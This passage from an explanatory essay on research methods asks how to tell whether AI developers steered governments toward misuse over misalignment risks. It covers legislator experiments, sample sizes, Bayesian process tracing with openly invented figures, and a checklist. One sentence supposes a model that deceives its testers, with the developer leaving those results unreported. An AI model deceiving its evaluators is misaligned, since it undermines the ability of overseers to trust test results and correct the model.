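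The experimenters measured offices' engagement by clicks on links and by registration for and attendance at a webinar. Stories and expert information both attracted more engagement than the control emails, by about the same amount. Schiff and Schiff (*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*) stress this similarity because people usually expect legislators to want expertise on a technical subject.

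The experiment shows that how an organisation presents AI can affect whether legislators pay attention. It doesn't show that they changed their minds about which danger was greatest, and the person who clicked may have been a legislator's assistant. The sender was also a think tank rather than a company that sells AI. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) describes economic, geopolitical and ethical frames as especially prominent in American AI policy, and a contrast between misuse and misalignment would cut across all three.

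An experiment by Adam Zelizer came closer to real lobbying because he met legislators in person. He prepared briefings on 16 real bills for a caucus in a southern state legislature and briefed each of about 75 legislators on four bills chosen at random, as he explains in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*. He could then compare about 300 briefed pairs of legislator and bill with about 900 unbriefed pairs, including the same legislators' views on other bills. *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer 2018) presents this as a direct test of the assumption, common in theories of lobbying, that information changes legislators' support. The Niskanen Center interprets the result optimistically, as a sign that legislators respond to expertise.

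Messages can also backfire. *When "Tried and True" Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (Winett, Niederdeppe et al., 2021) found that narratives could reduce state legislators' support for early childcare policies. An AI company's vivid story about a bioterrorist might likewise make some officials suspicious of the company, so an experiment should allow for effects in either direction.

The experiment should vary the type of risk and the source of the warning independently. Officials would receive a short briefing about either misuse or misalignment, from either an AI company or a government security agency, and a control group would receive one about an unrelated subject. The briefings should be equally long, alarming and well supported, and should propose the same remedy, such as more government testing. Otherwise officials may respond to a frightening number or a cheap remedy rather than to the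 type of risk.

Two weeks later, someone with no visible connection to the briefing asks the officials to divide a testing budget of 100 points between misuse and misalignment. The table shows invented averages for the points they assign to misuse. The control group's average is 48.

| Briefing | From a developer | From a security agency |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 54 | 58 |
| Misalignment | 46 | 46 |

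Changing which danger the briefing stresses shifts officials' answers by 8 points when a developer sends it (54 − 46) and by 12 when the agency does (58 − 46). Developers can therefore influence the priority, but the agency's effect is 4 points larger. The claim that companies shaped priorities by stressing misuse would look much weaker if officials who received the developer's misuse briefing had been at 48, in line with the control group.

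The comparison between sources needs a far larger sample than the comparison between dangers. If officials' answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, the researcher needs about 98 officials in each of the developer's two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the developer's 8-point effect at the 5 per cent significance level. To have the same chance of detecting the 4-point difference between the sources at the same significance level, the researcher needs about 784 officials in each of the four groups, or 3,136 in all. American state legislatures are large enough for a sample of that size, but a national security ministry is not.

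Researchers could use Zelizer's design to study smaller offices. They could prepare briefings on 16 specific AI risks, half of them kinds of misuse, and give each official four at random. If 20 officials each rated all 16 risks, researchers could compare 80 ratings of briefed risks with 240 ratings of unbriefed ones. Each official's ratings are not independent of each other, and colleagues may discuss their briefings, so these 320 ratings would provide less information than 320 independent ones.

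The senders must also be real. A researcher who put a developer's name on an invented message would deceive officials about who was lobbying them, so a developer and an agency would have to agree to send matched briefings. Those that agree may be unusually confident that the results will make them look good. Even a successful experiment would show only how a briefing can affect officials now, not whether briefings caused a decision in 2023, when officials knew less about AI and had heard fewer warnings.

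### Officials who learned of the threat from companies

All these methods treat security officials' concerns as separate from companies' framing. That assumption is wrong if the officials first learned of the threat from a company. Suppose a developer briefs an intelligence agency on biological misuse in 2023, the agency makes it a priority, and a year later wins a dispute with the same developer over testing. Under the conflict test, the agency's win would count as evidence that officials acted on their own concerns, although those concerns began with the developer.

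Something similar may have happened in the chip dispute. On 10 February 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren met Amodei and then announced a bipartisan bill with Banks to ban sales of certain AI chips to China, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026). The meeting probably didn't produce the bill, since senators from different parties seldom agree on one in an afternoon. But a study that treated Warren as representing national security and Nvidia as representing industry would miss that companies had spoken to both sides.

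Documents can sometimes show where an agency got its information, though the best ones are usually secret. They can't show what the agency would have believed if the company had said nothing. A developer may be the only organisation able to test its unreleased model, and its warning may be true. If a government laboratory found the same danger eight months later, that wouldn't prove the company had only brought the concern forward by eight months, because the laboratory may have looked for the danger only because of the warning.

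A company can also influence officials by choosing which true results to report. If it tells them how well a model helps with pathogens but not how often the model deceives its testers, they will worry about misuse for sound reasons and have little reason to ask about misalignment. A researcher could detect this selection from the company's unreported results, but couldn't use them to determine how officials would have ranked the two dangers had they seen everything. Asking the officials wouldn't settle it either, because by then they will have spent years working on misuse.

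## Weighing all the evidence together

Research on one government's priorities will usually give mixed results. Suppose the government's AI strategy covers the same topics as a developer's submission but shares little of its wording. Suppose also that the government hired a tester from the developer, then ruled against the company in a dispute. These findings are evenly split for and against company influence, but one may be stronger evidence than the other three combined. *Bayesian process tracing* weights each finding by how well it distinguishes between the rival explanations, then combines the weights.

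### Odds, ratios and decibels

The researcher starts with the *prior odds*, which express how much more probable one explanation is than another before anyone looks at the findings. For each finding, the researcher then estimates how probable it would be if each explanation were true. Dividing one probability by the other gives the *likelihood ratio*. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, says to multiply the prior odds by all the ratios:

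$$\frac{P(C \mid E)}{P(S \mid E)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(S)} \times \frac{P(E_1 \mid C)}{P(E_1 \mid S)} \times \dots \times \frac{P(E_n \mid C)}{P(E_n \mid S)}$$

Here $C$ is company influence, $S$ is officials' prior security concern, and $E_1$ to $E_n$ are the findings. The result is the *posterior odds*. A ratio above 1 favours company influence, and one below 1 favours prior concern.

A finding that we would expect under both explanations has a ratio near 1, however striking it looks. Suppose (all figures here are invented) that a lobbyist would boast of having changed a minister's mind 90 per cent of the time if it were true and 60 per cent of the time if it were false. The boast has a ratio of only 1.5. Suppose also that an official would admit to having been persuaded by a company 5 per cent of the time if it were true and 0.5 per cent of the time if it were false. The admission is unlikely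 either way, but its ratio is 10.

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, recommend treating testimony in this way. The evidence is that a particular person made the statement, and the researcher asks why that person might have made it under each explanation. They also recommend converting each ratio to decibels, the scale used for sound:

$$\text{weight of evidence} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid S)}$$

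| Likelihood ratio | 1 | 1.25 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decibels | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 20 | 30 |

Ratios below 1 become negative numbers, so a ratio of 0.5 is −3 decibels. The researcher can add weights instead of multiplying ratios. Fairfield and Charman argue that people judge strength of evidence better on this scale, because our senses also respond to proportional differences. One decibel is about the smallest difference in belief that anyone can reliably judge. They suggest treating about 30 decibels, the difference in sound between a quiet bedroom and a conversation, as decisive. They point out that one published illustration of a "smoking gun" had a ratio of 4, or 6 decibels, which is far too weak to be called one.

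### A tax reform in Chile

Fairfield had studied how unequal democracies manage to tax their economic elites. One case was a 2005 reform in Chile that abolished a tax subsidy for certain shareholders, who belonged to the richest 0.5 per cent. The right-wing opposition had a majority in the senate and had long defended the subsidy. During that year's presidential campaign, its candidate blamed the government for inequality. President Ricardo Lagos replied by publicly challenging the opposition to help abolish the subsidy, and it did. Fairfield argues that the opposition feared losing votes if it refused.

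In an appendix to the article, Fairfield and Charman compare this explanation with three rivals. Chile's stable institutions might have encouraged the parties to cooperate, the opposition's wealthy supporters might have had less left to lose, or the opposition might have been following the typical voter's economic interests, as it would have done without the challenge. The table shows how strongly, in decibels, each finding favours Fairfield's explanation over each rival.

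| Finding | Stable institutions | Less to lose | Typical voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier governments had repeatedly dropped the idea because the right resisted | 30 | 3 | 30 |
| Lagos and a finance official said the challenge had worked | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| The government had failed to negotiate the change with business | 26 | 30 | 26 |
| An adviser to the right said its legislators feared losing votes | 30 | 30 | 0 |
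| A newspaper close to the right reported that the candidate's advisers saw the proposal as a trap | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| A right-wing deputy said the party had given way to protect its candidate | 30 | 30 | 29 |
| Total | 156 | 133 | 115 |

With these totals, a sceptical reader who began with odds of about 100,000 to 1 against Fairfield's explanation would still end up favouring it over its nearest rival by 65 decibels. When Fairfield and Charman weakened most of the ratios fiftyfold, the nearest rival still needed prior odds of about 40 decibels in its favour to end up equally likely.

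The second and last rows are the most useful for research on AI companies. Lagos had a strong incentive to take credit, so his account is worth only 10 decibels. The deputy's account embarrassed his own party. Fairfield and Charman put the chance of hearing it at 5 per cent if Fairfield was right and about 0.005 per cent if she was wrong. A developer's statement that a government plan reflects its advice is like Lagos's claim, while an admission from an official who disliked the developer would be more like the deputy's.

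The appendix also shows how unreliable such estimates can be. The order in which a researcher considers the findings should not affect the result, so Fairfield and Charman repeated the exercise in a new order. For some of the explanations, their first new estimates differed from the originals by several orders of magnitude. They then revised the estimates until the two versions agreed. They had picked this reform because the evidence was clear-cut, and Fairfield had done 216 interviews in Chile, so a researcher with a few public documents about an AI strategy should expect less reliable estimates.

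### A worked example with five findings

In this invented example, a government has published an AI strategy that puts misuse first. A researcher wants to know whether a developer persuaded it to do so or whether officials already had that priority because of their security work. The researcher assumes for now that one of these explanations is true and starts with even odds.

| Finding | Probability under company influence | Probability under prior concern | Ratio | Reason |
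|---|---|---|---|---|
| The strategy's topics match the developer's | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | Security officials would have chosen most of the same topics anyway |
| Little shared wording remains after correction | 40% | 80% | 0.5 | Persuaded officials often borrow phrases, but many rewrite them |
| The government hired its head of testing from the developer before the decision | 50% | 25% | 2 | The hire could have carried the company's view, but worried governments also need testers |
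| A government with much less exposure has similar priorities | 30% | 75% | 0.4 | Shared threats would affect both governments, whereas the developer had little contact with one of them |
| The developer lost a dispute with the security agency | 20% | 80% | 0.25 | A company able to set the government's priorities should win more often when it disagrees with officials |

The posterior odds are:

$$1 \times 1.5 \times 0.5 \times 2 \times 0.4 \times 0.25 = 0.15$$

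In decibels, the sum is 1.8 − 3.0 + 3.0 − 4.0 − 6.0 = −8.2, which corresponds to odds of about 0.15 to 1 for company influence over prior concern. The probability of company influence is therefore 0.15 / 1.15, or 13 per cent, and prior concern is nearly seven times as probable.

The hire and the lack of shared wording cancel out exactly. Together, the other government's priorities and the lost dispute easily outweigh the topic match, the finding a critic of the company would probably have noticed first.

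All five findings together amount to about 8 decibels, less than Fairfield and Charman gave to Lagos's claim of credit alone, so a reader's prior odds still matter a great deal. A reader who initially thought company influence ten times as probable as prior concern would end with odds of 1.5 to 1, or 60 per cent, in favour of company influence. Fairfield and Charman suggest that researchers can publish their ratios and let readers supply their own prior odds, which seems best when the evidence is this weak.

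### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose the researcher finds a newspaper article from May saying that a briefing from the developer changed the minister's mind. In December an official tells the researcher the same story. On its own, each item would have a ratio of 4. Multiplying the result by both ratios gives 0.15 × 4 × 4, or 2.4, and the probability of company influence rises from 13 to 71 per cent.

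But the official may have got the story from the newspaper. The correct rule for two findings is:

$$P(E_1 \text{ and } E_2 \mid C) = P(E_1 \mid C) \times P(E_2 \mid C \text{ and } E_1)$$

The researcher has to ask how surprising the interview is, given the article. If officials tend to repeat what they have read whether or not it is true, the interview's ratio might be only 1.1. The odds are then 0.15 × 4 × 1.1, or 0.66, which gives company influence a 40 per cent chance and reverses the conclusion reached by double counting.

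Fairfield and Charman use a similar pair of sources to correct the common misunderstanding that two sources are dependent only if one caused the other. A December interview can't have caused a May article, but the two can still be dependent, because learning of one changes how much we expect the other. Collecting different kinds of source doesn't by itself make the evidence independent, since an interview, a news story and a think-tank report may all rely on the same lobbyist.

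Measurements can overlap too. Two documents on the same topics will share many ordinary phrases about them, so a wording comparison that includes those phrases would partly measure the topic match again. The example removes them, which makes it reasonable to count topics and wording separately.

### Choosing the ratios after seeing the answer

A researcher who had expected to find company influence might be disappointed by 13 per cent and revisit the ratios. The hire was very senior, so its ratio rises from 2 to 4. The other government probably read the developer's reports, so its ratio rises from 0.4 to 0.8. The developer may not have cared much about the dispute, so that ratio rises from 0.25 to 0.6. The new odds are 1.5 × 0.5 × 4 × 0.8 × 0.6, or 1.44, which gives company influence a 59 per cent chance. Each change has a plausible excuse, and a reader who saw only the final table would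 not notice anything odd.

Writing down the ratio for every possible result before looking at the evidence stops researchers from treating a developer's win as strong evidence of company influence but dismissing a loss. Under each explanation, the probabilities of winning and losing must add up to 100 per cent. If the developer would lose the dispute 20 per cent of the time under company influence and 80 per cent under prior concern, it would win 80 and 20 per cent of the time, so a win would have a ratio of 4. If a researcher instead treats a loss as almost meaningless, with probabilities of 72 and 80 per cent, a win would have a ratio of only 1.4 (28 divided by 20).

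It would also help if people with no stake in the answer set the ratios. In *A Seminal Achievement*, a review of Fairfield and Charman's later book on the method, Bennett (2022) suggests experiments to test whether groups estimate ratios better than individual scholars. But nobody knows the true ratios, so there is nothing to score the estimates against.

### Which finding decides the result

Two people can honestly assign different ratios to the same five findings. The table compares a sceptic, who doubts that companies shaped the strategy, with a believer, who thinks they did. Both start from even odds. The last column shows how the believer's final odds would change if they accepted the sceptic's ratio for the finding in that row alone.

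| Finding | Sceptic's ratio | Believer's ratio | Believer's odds after accepting the sceptic's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic match | 1.2 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Little shared wording | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Hire from the developer | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Similar priorities elsewhere | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Lost dispute | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Final odds | 0.02 | 3.0 | |
| Chance of company influence | 2% | 75% | |

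The believer could accept the sceptic's ratio for any one of the first four findings and still favour company influence. Accepting the sceptic's ratio for the lost dispute would lower the believer's probability of company influence to 25 per cent. That finding accounts for 9.5 of the 21.5 decibels between the two people, more than twice as much as any other. If the sceptic accepted the believer's ratio for the dispute, the sceptic's odds would rise only to 0.19, a probability of about 16 per cent.

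The disagreement is mostly about how much the developer cared about the dispute. The believer thinks the developer had little at stake and saved its influence for the strategy, whereas the sceptic thinks it fought as hard as it could. A researcher with one month left should therefore look for lobbying records and letters about the dispute rather than compare the texts again. If the chief executive had met three ministers about the dispute, the believer would have to lower the ratio of 0.9 considerably.

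Fairfield and Charman expect explicit numbers to be most valuable for this kind of work, because they show where scholars disagree. The numbers don't have to be exact for that. The researcher would go to the same archive with any reasonable set of numbers in which the two people differ most about the dispute.

### The dispute over numerical weights

The most obvious objection is that nobody can know that a finding is 40 per cent probable rather than 30. Fairfield and Charman concede that numbers may just disguise the vagueness of ordinary language "with false precision". A physicist can often calculate the probability of a measurement from a theory and a description of the instrument, but no such procedure exists for an interview with an official. Fairfield and Charman doubt that ranges help much, since someone still has to choose the endpoints.

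Because the ratios are multiplied together, their errors multiply too. If each of the five original ratios could be wrong by a factor of two, the final odds could be wrong by a factor of 32, and the chance of company influence could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 83 per cent. The odds would be that far off only if all five errors pointed the same way, which is unlikely if the errors are random but quite possible if they come from one researcher's bias.

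In *Updating Bayesian(s)*, the political scientist Sherry Zaks (2020) accepts that the method is a useful framework for moving between theory and evidence, but concludes that in its current state it "introduces more bias than it corrects". One of her main objections is that real explanations overlap. Scholars often claim only that another cause also matters. For example, greed and grievance can both lead people to join a rebellion, so evidence for one need not count against the other. Zaks argues that if a researcher treats overlapping explanations as mutually exclusive, "nearly every term in the equation is inaccurate".

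Bennett and colleagues reply, as they did with the research on mass protest, that explanations can share causes and still exclude one another if they are worded carefully. They add that Bayes' rule still holds when explanations overlap, although the calculation becomes awkward.

The worked example shows how much the result can depend on which explanations the researcher includes. It left out the mixed explanation, in which officials chose a list of risks and companies then narrowed it. Suppose the researcher adds this explanation, gives all three explanations the same prior probability, and estimates new ratios (again invented) comparing the mixed explanation with prior concern.

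| Finding | Probability under mixed explanation | Probability under prior concern | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic match | 90% | 60% | 1.5 |
| Little shared wording | 60% | 80% | 0.75 |
| Hire from the developer | 40% | 25% | 1.6 |
| Similar priorities elsewhere | 60% | 75% | 0.8 |
| Lost dispute | 40% | 80% | 0.5 |

The product is 0.72, so the odds for company influence, prior concern and the mixed explanation are 0.15 to 1 to 0.72. Dividing each by their total gives 8, 53 and 39 per cent. Prior concern was at 87 per cent in the first calculation, which left out the mixed explanation. With it included, there is a 47 per cent chance that the developer made some difference. The five findings are good evidence against the developer having supplied the whole priority, but poor evidence on whether it narrowed a list that officials already had.

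Adding the third explanation took only one new ratio for each finding. Bennett explains that the researcher can compare every explanation with the same reference, here prior concern, and calculate the remaining ratios from those. This addresses Zaks's worry that the number of comparisons would grow rapidly as explanations were added.

Researchers agree less about when the arithmetic is worth doing. Alan Jacobs, another reviewer of the book, thinks it is most useful when findings conflict, because traditional case studies have no principled way to weigh them. But Fairfield and Charman warned in 2017 that this is also when arbitrary choices of number can reverse the result. They also found the full procedure laborious. Their appendix on the Chilean reform was longer than the original article, which covered that case and three others.

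Bennett expects most researchers to use the logic informally, or to calculate weights for only one or two important findings. That seems right for research on AI policy, where few findings provide more than a few decibels of evidence. A table giving each likelihood ratio and the reasons for it, with a test of which ratio matters most, would be more informative than a headline figure of 13 per cent.

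### A checklist for published claims of influence

Readers can check most claims that a company influenced a government without doing any arithmetic. Five questions cover the commonest faults.

1. *Do the researchers name the rival explanations?* The rivals should include prior concern and at least one mixed explanation, worded so that only one can be true.
2. *Do they test the direction of influence?* They need dated texts from both sides, going back to before the government revealed its priority.
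3. *Do they remove the baseline text?* Only wording that the government had not already used should count, and there should be more of it than unrelated documents share.
4. *Do they justify the comparison group?* The less exposed government should resemble the others in its threats, alliances and security agencies, and the researchers should say whether the same companies were lobbying it as well.
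5. *Do they report null results?* Suppose researchers examine 20 unrelated decisions, each with a 5 per cent chance of matching a company's request by accident. There is a 64 per cent chance of at least one match. If they publish only that one, readers will see a company that got what it asked for and never learn about the other 19 decisions.
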